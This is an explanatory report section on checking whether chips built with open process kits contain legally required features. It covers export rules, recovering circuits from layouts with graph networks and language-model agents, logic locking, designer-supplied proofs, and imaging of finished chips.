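US export rules do not normally cover published information. Under the Export Administration Regulations, technology counts as published once it is available to the public with no restriction on passing it on, for example on a website that anyone can visit. SKY130, GF180MCU and IHP's open kit all fit that description, as do the designs that Tiny Tapeout and Google's free runs put into public repositories. A student in any country can download them without an export licence, which supports SkyWater's statement that no export controls apply to its kit.

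EU law has a similar exception. The dual-use regulation that Europractice follows does not control technology "in the public domain", and a copyright licence such as Apache 2.0 does not take a file out of the public domain for this purpose. Both EU and US law have exceptions or special conditions for some kinds of information, and US law treats certain published encryption software separately.

A design kit under a non-disclosure agreement does not count as published, because the people who hold it may not pass it on. Sending it abroad is an export. In the US, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if it happens inside the country, which is why some university classes have a second set of tools.

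The same distinction applies to a customer's own circuit. Sending a private layout from the US to a factory in Singapore is an export of technology, and Georgia Tech warns researchers that the file may fall under US export rules. The sender rarely needs a licence for an ordinary 180 nm controller, since most such designs are in EAR99 or a lightly controlled class, but still has to know the design's class and who will receive the chips.

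Publishing a design does not exempt the resulting chips from export controls. Georgia Tech notes that the exclusion for openly published university research does not extend to physical goods. A Tiny Tapeout board is an export when it crosses a border, even though its circuits are free to download. Sanctions can separately forbid an operator from doing business with a particular person, whatever the product is.

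Export law gives governments little control over who learns to design for an open kit, and they cannot take back copies already downloaded. The law still applies when a customer sends a private layout abroad, and again when the operator of a shared wafer run ships the finished chips. A customer who orders from a domestic foundry and keeps the chips in the country may never be subject to it. To check such orders for a missing feature, a government would need a domestic law that applied to the operator or the foundry.

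## Checking what the design does

A foundry that receives a finished layout can work out the whole circuit, because the layout contains everything needed to build it. Working out what the circuit does is harder. Software can check for a required feature if the rule prescribes one exact block for every chip. But if designers may build the feature in their own way, somebody has to work out what thousands of unlabelled gates do, and current methods manage this only for fairly small circuits. Even someone who fully understands a general-purpose chip cannot tell from the design what its buyer will do with it.

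### From shapes to gates

Software first finds the transistors. A transistor forms wherever a strip of polysilicon crosses an area of active silicon, so the program looks for overlaps between shapes on those two layers. It then follows the metal shapes, and the contacts that join one layer to the next, to determine what each transistor connects to. *PyCells for an Open Semiconductor Industry* (2016) explains that layout-versus-schematic tools do this routinely.

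The software next groups the transistors into logic gates. The GDSII format helps because it stores a repeated drawing once and refers to it wherever it appears, according to *From GDSII to Wafer* (2026), so a digital layout made with OpenROAD is largely a list of named cells and their positions. On an open kit, those cells come from a public library that gives the function of each one, so anybody with the file can identify the gates. If the names are missing, a program can compare the shapes with those in the library. Hand-drawn cells take longer, but the software can still work out their function from their transistors.

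Checking a design is much harder for someone who has only the finished chip. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes how an analyst has to remove the package, strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer under an electron microscope and trace the wires in the images. Dust or uneven etching can introduce errors that spread to every later step. The review criticises almost all netlist analysis methods for assuming that the netlist has no errors. That assumption is reasonable for a foundry, because its netlist comes straight from the layout.

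### Recognising what the gates do

Engineers call a chip's netlist at this stage a "sea of gates". To analyze it, software first groups the gates using patterns in how they are connected. The bits of a number usually pass through near-identical strips of logic, and the flip-flops that store one number usually share a control signal. The flip-flops that record a controller's current step depend on their own earlier values, so their wiring forms loops.

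The software then compares each group with a library of known blocks, such as adders or encryption circuits. If a group seems to match, a solver can try to prove that it gives the same output as the library block for every possible input. Finally, an analyst combines the recognised blocks into a description of what the chip computes and interprets its purpose. *CRESS* (2026) defines the end point as a reconstruction good enough for the formal verification used in ordinary chip design. Karadağ and colleagues found that most research covers grouping and matching, and that only human experts have done the final interpretation.

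Graph neural networks are now a common way to label the gates. They treat each gate as a point in a graph and learn from the gates around it. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong Code, Right Structure*, evaluated one with 37 small arithmetic circuits, using 22 for training. It labeled 97.1% of gates correctly. When they rebuilt the test circuits with different kinds of adders and multipliers that did the same arithmetic, accuracy fell to 92.8%. Replacing the 22 training circuits with the same number of more varied ones, written by language models, raised it to 94.5%.

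Even 97% accuracy would leave about 100 wrong labels in a circuit the size of the Tiny Tapeout animation, which has 3,374 cells. Labels that accurate can point a reviewer to the multipliers, but they can't prove that a required check is missing. Another network, *RELIC-GNN* (2025), can search netlists of millions of gates, but only for the flip-flops that hold a controller's current step.

Language models can go further and rewrite a netlist as readable source code. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTLREX*, recovered all 30 circuits from a 2022 design contest and showed that each result matched the original for every input. These circuits do arithmetic and have no memory, so their outputs depend only on the current inputs. In one case, after several wrong attempts, the model selected a test in which two inputs added up to 511 and then to 512. The circuit treated the second total as −512,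 which showed that the sum was a signed 10-bit number, and the model corrected its code.

Most useful chips do have memory. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) divided the netlists of circuits with memory into pieces, each containing all the logic that decides the next value of a group of related flip-flops. A separate language-model agent rewrote each piece, and a formal checker either proved the new version equivalent or returned an input on which it failed. Other agents then combined the pieces. A run counted as a success only if the final code was proven equivalent to the netlist and had less than 40% as many basic logic operators. The operator limit ruled out gate-by-gate copies, which would also pass the proof.

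On the main set of circuits, 88 of 119 runs succeeded, compared with 7 of 152 attempts in which a model received the whole netlist at once. The table gives some individual results.

| Circuit | Gates | Model | Successful runs | Typical cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small controller (b10) | 111 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 10 | $0.28 |
| The same controller | 111 | GPT-6.1-sol | 3 of 3 | $1.03 |
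| Serial-port controller (sasc) | 882 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 of 10 | $0.71 |
| Small RISC-V processor (serv) | 1,648 | GPT-6.1-sol | 3 of 3 | $5.89 |
| DES encryption circuit | 3,375 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | $5.15 |
| Part of an Intel 80386 processor, with an earlier version of the method | 20,794 | GPT-6.1-sol | 1 of 2 | $25.22 |

The largest circuit that the final version recovered was a 4,909-gate controller for exchanging data between chips, which it recovered in one run out of four. A shuttle operator could afford this, but circuit size is a problem. Tiny Tapeout planned for about 1,000 logic cells on a GF180MCU tile. At that density, the usable area of a full wafer.space slot would hold about 230,000 cells, about 47 times the controller's gate count. Current methods could therefore help an operator understand most single tiles, but nobody has shown that they work on a whole slot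 full of logic.

Published accuracy figures also deserve some caution. Karadağ and colleagues tried to reproduce the key results of earlier papers using all 30 sets of code and data those papers had released, and succeeded for only seven papers. Most failures were due to missing test files, so the original results were not necessarily wrong.

### A worked example

A foundry enforcing a rule has to decide whether a known block is present, whether the rest of the chip can bypass it, and whether this kind of chip needs the block. A hypothetical motor controller illustrates the first two checks.

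Suppose a law says that a motor may run only when the machine knows its position and is outside a prohibited area. The chip has three inputs: r is 1 when the user asks the motor to run, a is 1 when the position is valid, and b is 1 when the position is inside the prohibited area. The required check and the motor output m are

ok = a AND NOT b

m = r AND ok

Software can test whether the check is present by trying all four combinations of a and b and recording the value on every wire. For ab = 00, 01, 10 and 11, the check must give 0, 0, 1 and 0. A wire with that pattern carries the result of the check, whichever gates the designer used. A real location check has far too many inputs for such a table, so software would have to use a solver or compare the layout with a reference copy, as the existing precheck does for the Caravel frame. Comparing with a reference copy is much simpler, which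 is a good reason for a regulator to publish a block and require everyone to use it unchanged.

Now suppose an engineer added an input t to run the motor on a test bench, and forgot to remove it:

m = r AND (ok OR t)

The check is still there, so a search for it succeeds. To find the fault, the foundry needs to know whether the motor can ever run while the check says no. It can add a signal called bad, which is 1 exactly when that happens:

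bad = m AND NOT ok

In the original circuit, bad is r AND ok AND NOT ok, which is always 0. In the altered circuit, it simplifies to r AND t AND NOT ok. The result is 1 for three of the 16 input combinations, those with r and t at 1 and ab at 00, 01 or 11. On a larger circuit, a solver can find such a combination, or prove that there is none, without trying every combination.

A poorly worded property can hold even when the design is faulty. "The motor never runs while ok is 0" would hold even if a wiring mistake fixed a at 1 and b at 0, because ok would then always be 1. A better property is that m is 1 only when the signals on the chip's own pins are a = 1 and b = 0. Even this does not show that the signals come from a real satellite receiver, which an inspector would have to check on the finished machine.

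Neither test shows whether the law applies to this chip, since a motor controller's layout does not reveal which machine it is for. A foundry can check this itself only if the law defines the kind of chip by something visible in the layout. That is possible for AI accelerators, because software could count the multipliers and estimate the highest clock speed from the wiring, which together give the chip's peak speed. A rule for drone controllers would have to rely on what the customer says about the end use.

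### Chips whose function comes later

Software determines what a general-purpose processor does. Efe and colleagues recovered a complete small RISC-V processor, but a foundry that did the same would learn only that the chip was a processor. The KianV chips keep their programs on a separate memory chip, which the foundry never sees. If the required feature is a piece of software, the foundry cannot tell from the layout whether the customer will install it.

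A foundry cannot tell from the layout of a reconfigurable chip, such as an FPGA, which circuit it will eventually contain. Karadağ and colleagues explain that most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off and reload it from another chip. Their layout shows rows of logic blocks that can become almost any circuit. Software could recognise this regular structure, so a rule could treat reconfigurable chips as a separate category.

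Some designers also hide parts of an ordinary circuit from the foundry because they worry that it will copy or alter their design. In logic locking, the designer adds gates controlled by a secret key and loads the key only after the chips come back. A simple version passes a signal through an XOR gate with one key bit, which flips the signal if the bit is 1 and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Sixteen such bits allow 65,536 keys, and only the correct one is sure to make the chip work as intended.

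Efe and colleagues tried their method on circuits locked in this way. In all eight runs on the main set of locked circuits, the method produced correct code for the locked circuit, including its key inputs, but never recovered the original design. When asked to guess the keys, GPT-6.1-sol was right in 69 of 120 replies, and two Claude models were right in 6 of 150. A foundry could not rely on these guesses because it cannot tell which are right without the original design or a working chip.

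A solver can still check a locked design for a required feature by treating the key bits as extra inputs and testing the property for every key. If the motor controller's designer locks the part that produces r but leaves the position check and the final gate unlocked, m is still r AND ok, so the motor cannot run without permission, whatever the key is. A regulator could therefore let designers lock everything except the required feature and its connection to the output.

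### Proofs supplied by the designer

The designer already understands the circuit, so it may be easier for the designer to prove that a feature works than for the foundry to work this out from the design. The idea comes from proof-carrying code. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) points out that the user of such code does not have to trust whoever produced it. The foundry would check the proof once, before anyone made the masks, so the chip would not need to check proofs itself, as it would under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal.

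Drzevitzky, Kastens and Platzner applied the idea to hardware in 2009 so that a running system with an FPGA could load a circuit from an untrusted supplier. The customer specifies the function, and the supplier returns a circuit and a proof that it computes that function for every input. The survey *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018) classes this as equivalence checking for combinational circuits, which have no memory. The customer writes the whole specification, so this approach suits someone who knows exactly what the circuit should do.

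A regulator would normally care about only one part of a chip. In 2011 and 2012, Love, Jin and Makris developed a version that fits this case better. The buyer and seller of a circuit design agree in advance on security properties that limit what the circuit may do without specifying everything it does. The seller writes the circuit in Verilog and proves the properties in Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. The buyer then runs Coq to check the proof. Love, Jin and Makris demonstrated the method on a simple example with two alternative circuits. The proof concerns the source code, so a foundry would also need to know that the layout matches that code.

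*Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3* (2014) extends the approach to circuits with memory and to any safety property, meaning a statement that something bad never happens. The customer writes the property. The producer supplies the circuit together with an invariant, a statement that is true when the chip starts and stays true after every clock tick. The customer's software checks three things:

1. The invariant holds when the chip starts.
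2. If it holds before a clock tick, it holds afterwards.
3. Whenever it holds, nothing bad is happening.

Suppose the motor controller stores the result of its latest position check in a flip-flop p, and a second flip-flop m drives the motor. At each tick, p takes the value of ok and m takes the value of r AND ok. Both start at 0. The invariant is "if m is 1, then p is 1". It holds at the start because m is 0. After any tick, m can be 1 only if ok was 1, in which case p is 1 too. The motor therefore never runs without a successful check, however long the chip operates. Finding an invariant for a large circuit can be very hard, but to check one, the software only has to consider a single tick.

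*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) sets AI agents a similar task. The agent receives a circuit made of AND gates, inverters and memory elements, with one output named "bad". It must prove that this output cannot become 1 within a fixed number of clock ticks. The proof can be up to 16 megabytes. A small, trusted program has three minutes to check it, so nobody needs to trust the agent or the software that found the proof. The limit on clock ticks is a serious weakness for enforcement, because at 50 MHz a proof covering 1,000 ticks covers only the first 20 microseconds of the chip's operation.

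A regulator using this approach would have to write the property itself, because a designer could choose one that was true but useless. The designer would supply the proof and say which pins carry the relevant signals. The foundry or shuttle operator should then check the proof against a netlist it extracts from the layout. If it used the designer's netlist without comparing it to the extracted one, the proof might apply to a different circuit from the one on the masks.

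The computing time looks manageable for small chips. The final equivalence proofs in Efe and colleagues' runs typically took two seconds in total, and never more than 251. But none of the operators' current prechecks requires a proof about what the circuit does. Beginners who draw their first circuit in Wokwi would also need a template that included both the required feature and its proof. A customer who said the law did not apply to their chip would not have to supply a proof, so somebody would still need to judge whether the claim was true.

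### Looking inside finished chips

Even if the foundry has checked a layout, the chip in a machine may have been made from a different layout. Inspectors can photograph the chip and compare it with the approved layout. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, reports the best test of this method, on four chips made in processes between 90 and 28 nm.

Researchers tested whether they could detect a factory secretly altering a design. One team made ten small changes to each chip's design file, since it could not change the finished chips. A second team, which did not know where the changes were, had to find them. It ground and etched away the silicon from the back, photographed the lowest layers with an electron microscope, and aligned the images with the file. Software looked for logic cells where the file had only filler, and for cells that did not look like others of the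 same type.

| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Hours for imaging and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | About 36 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | About 26 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | About 58 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | About 40 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. At 28 nm, the software flagged 367 cells, but only seven were real changes, so a person would have had to check about 52 cells for each one. A speck of dust or hair could hide a whole row of cells on that chip. The 90 nm chip produced far more false alarms than the 65 and 40 nm chips, although its cells are the largest, so clean images seem to matter as much as the manufacturing process. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Puschner said the results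 "give cause for cautious optimism".

They did not test the open kits' 130 and 180 nm processes, but the larger cells should be easier to see. Inspectors would also notice a missing location check more easily than one changed cell, because the check contains many cells. They would still need the approved layout for comparison. The method destroys the chip, so it works for samples but cannot clear a particular chip for use.

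Andrew Huang's infrared method leaves the chip intact. Silicon is transparent to light at wavelengths above about 1,000 nm, so a slightly modified digital camera can photograph the circuit through the back of the chip. Huang (2023) introduced the technique with a light source of about 1,050 nm. *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* describes a machine that photographs a whole chip in minutes. The method requires the chip's maker to leave the back exposed, and polishing the back gives a clearer picture.

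Huang photographed a SKY130 chip from one of Google's free runs and laid the published design file over the image. He thinks the method has "a reasonable chance" of counting all the gates on a chip at 130 nm. At 22 nm the gates are too small to count this way, but he estimates that an image can still rule out hidden extra logic larger than a couple of dozen flip-flops. Puschner and colleagues measured detection rates in a test with planted changes, whereas Huang's estimates are judgements about what the images can resolve.

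The light cannot show most of the wiring above the transistors, so Huang would verify the connections by combining the images with a scan chain, a built-in test path that loads values into the flip-flops and reads back the results. The images alone could still help an inspector look for a mandated feature. If the feature kept a 128-bit key in flip-flops, it would need 128 of them, and an inspector with the approved layout could see whether that part of the chip contained something of the right size. An empty area would be strong evidence that the feature was missing, but finding circuitry there would not prove that it worked.

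### What publishing every design adds

If a designer publishes the source code, reviewers can skip most of the work of recovering the circuit. They can read the names and comments, simulate the circuit and test whether it has the required property. The names and comments can be wrong, but they don't affect the circuit that the software generates from the code. Google's free runs also required source files that reproduced the submitted layout, so an outsider could confirm that the published code belonged to the chip.

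Published designs also make reused circuits easier to recognise. Efe and colleagues gave a language model the whole netlist of a public serial-port controller, and it recovered the source code in four out of five attempts. When they changed the controller's behaviour in four places, the model failed all five times, apparently because it had been recalling the public version. A reviewer who recognises a familiar circuit therefore still has to prove that the circuit is an exact copy of the published one.

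Open kits also improve the inspection of finished chips. Karadağ and colleagues recommend photographing chips that combine an open design with an open kit and publishing the images with the correct layouts. They say that only this combination lets researchers share them legally. Other groups could then train and compare image-recognition software on the same chips.

Designs can be published without anybody reading them. Seven of Tiny Tapeout's 2026 runs contain 1,395 designs. One reviewer spending ten minutes on each would need almost six weeks of full-time work, and would probably learn little about the more complicated ones. Automated checks could reduce the work, and the public record would still be available if a suspicious chip turned up later. Huang argues that a credible risk of being caught discourages people from tampering with chips. It should also discourage them from leaving out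 a required feature.

Public review works only for designs that people have to publish. Someone who wanted to hide a missing feature could buy a private slot, so a regulator relying on public review would have to require publication on every run. Companies with trade secrets would object, and the regulator might have to offer them a confidential review by the operator instead.
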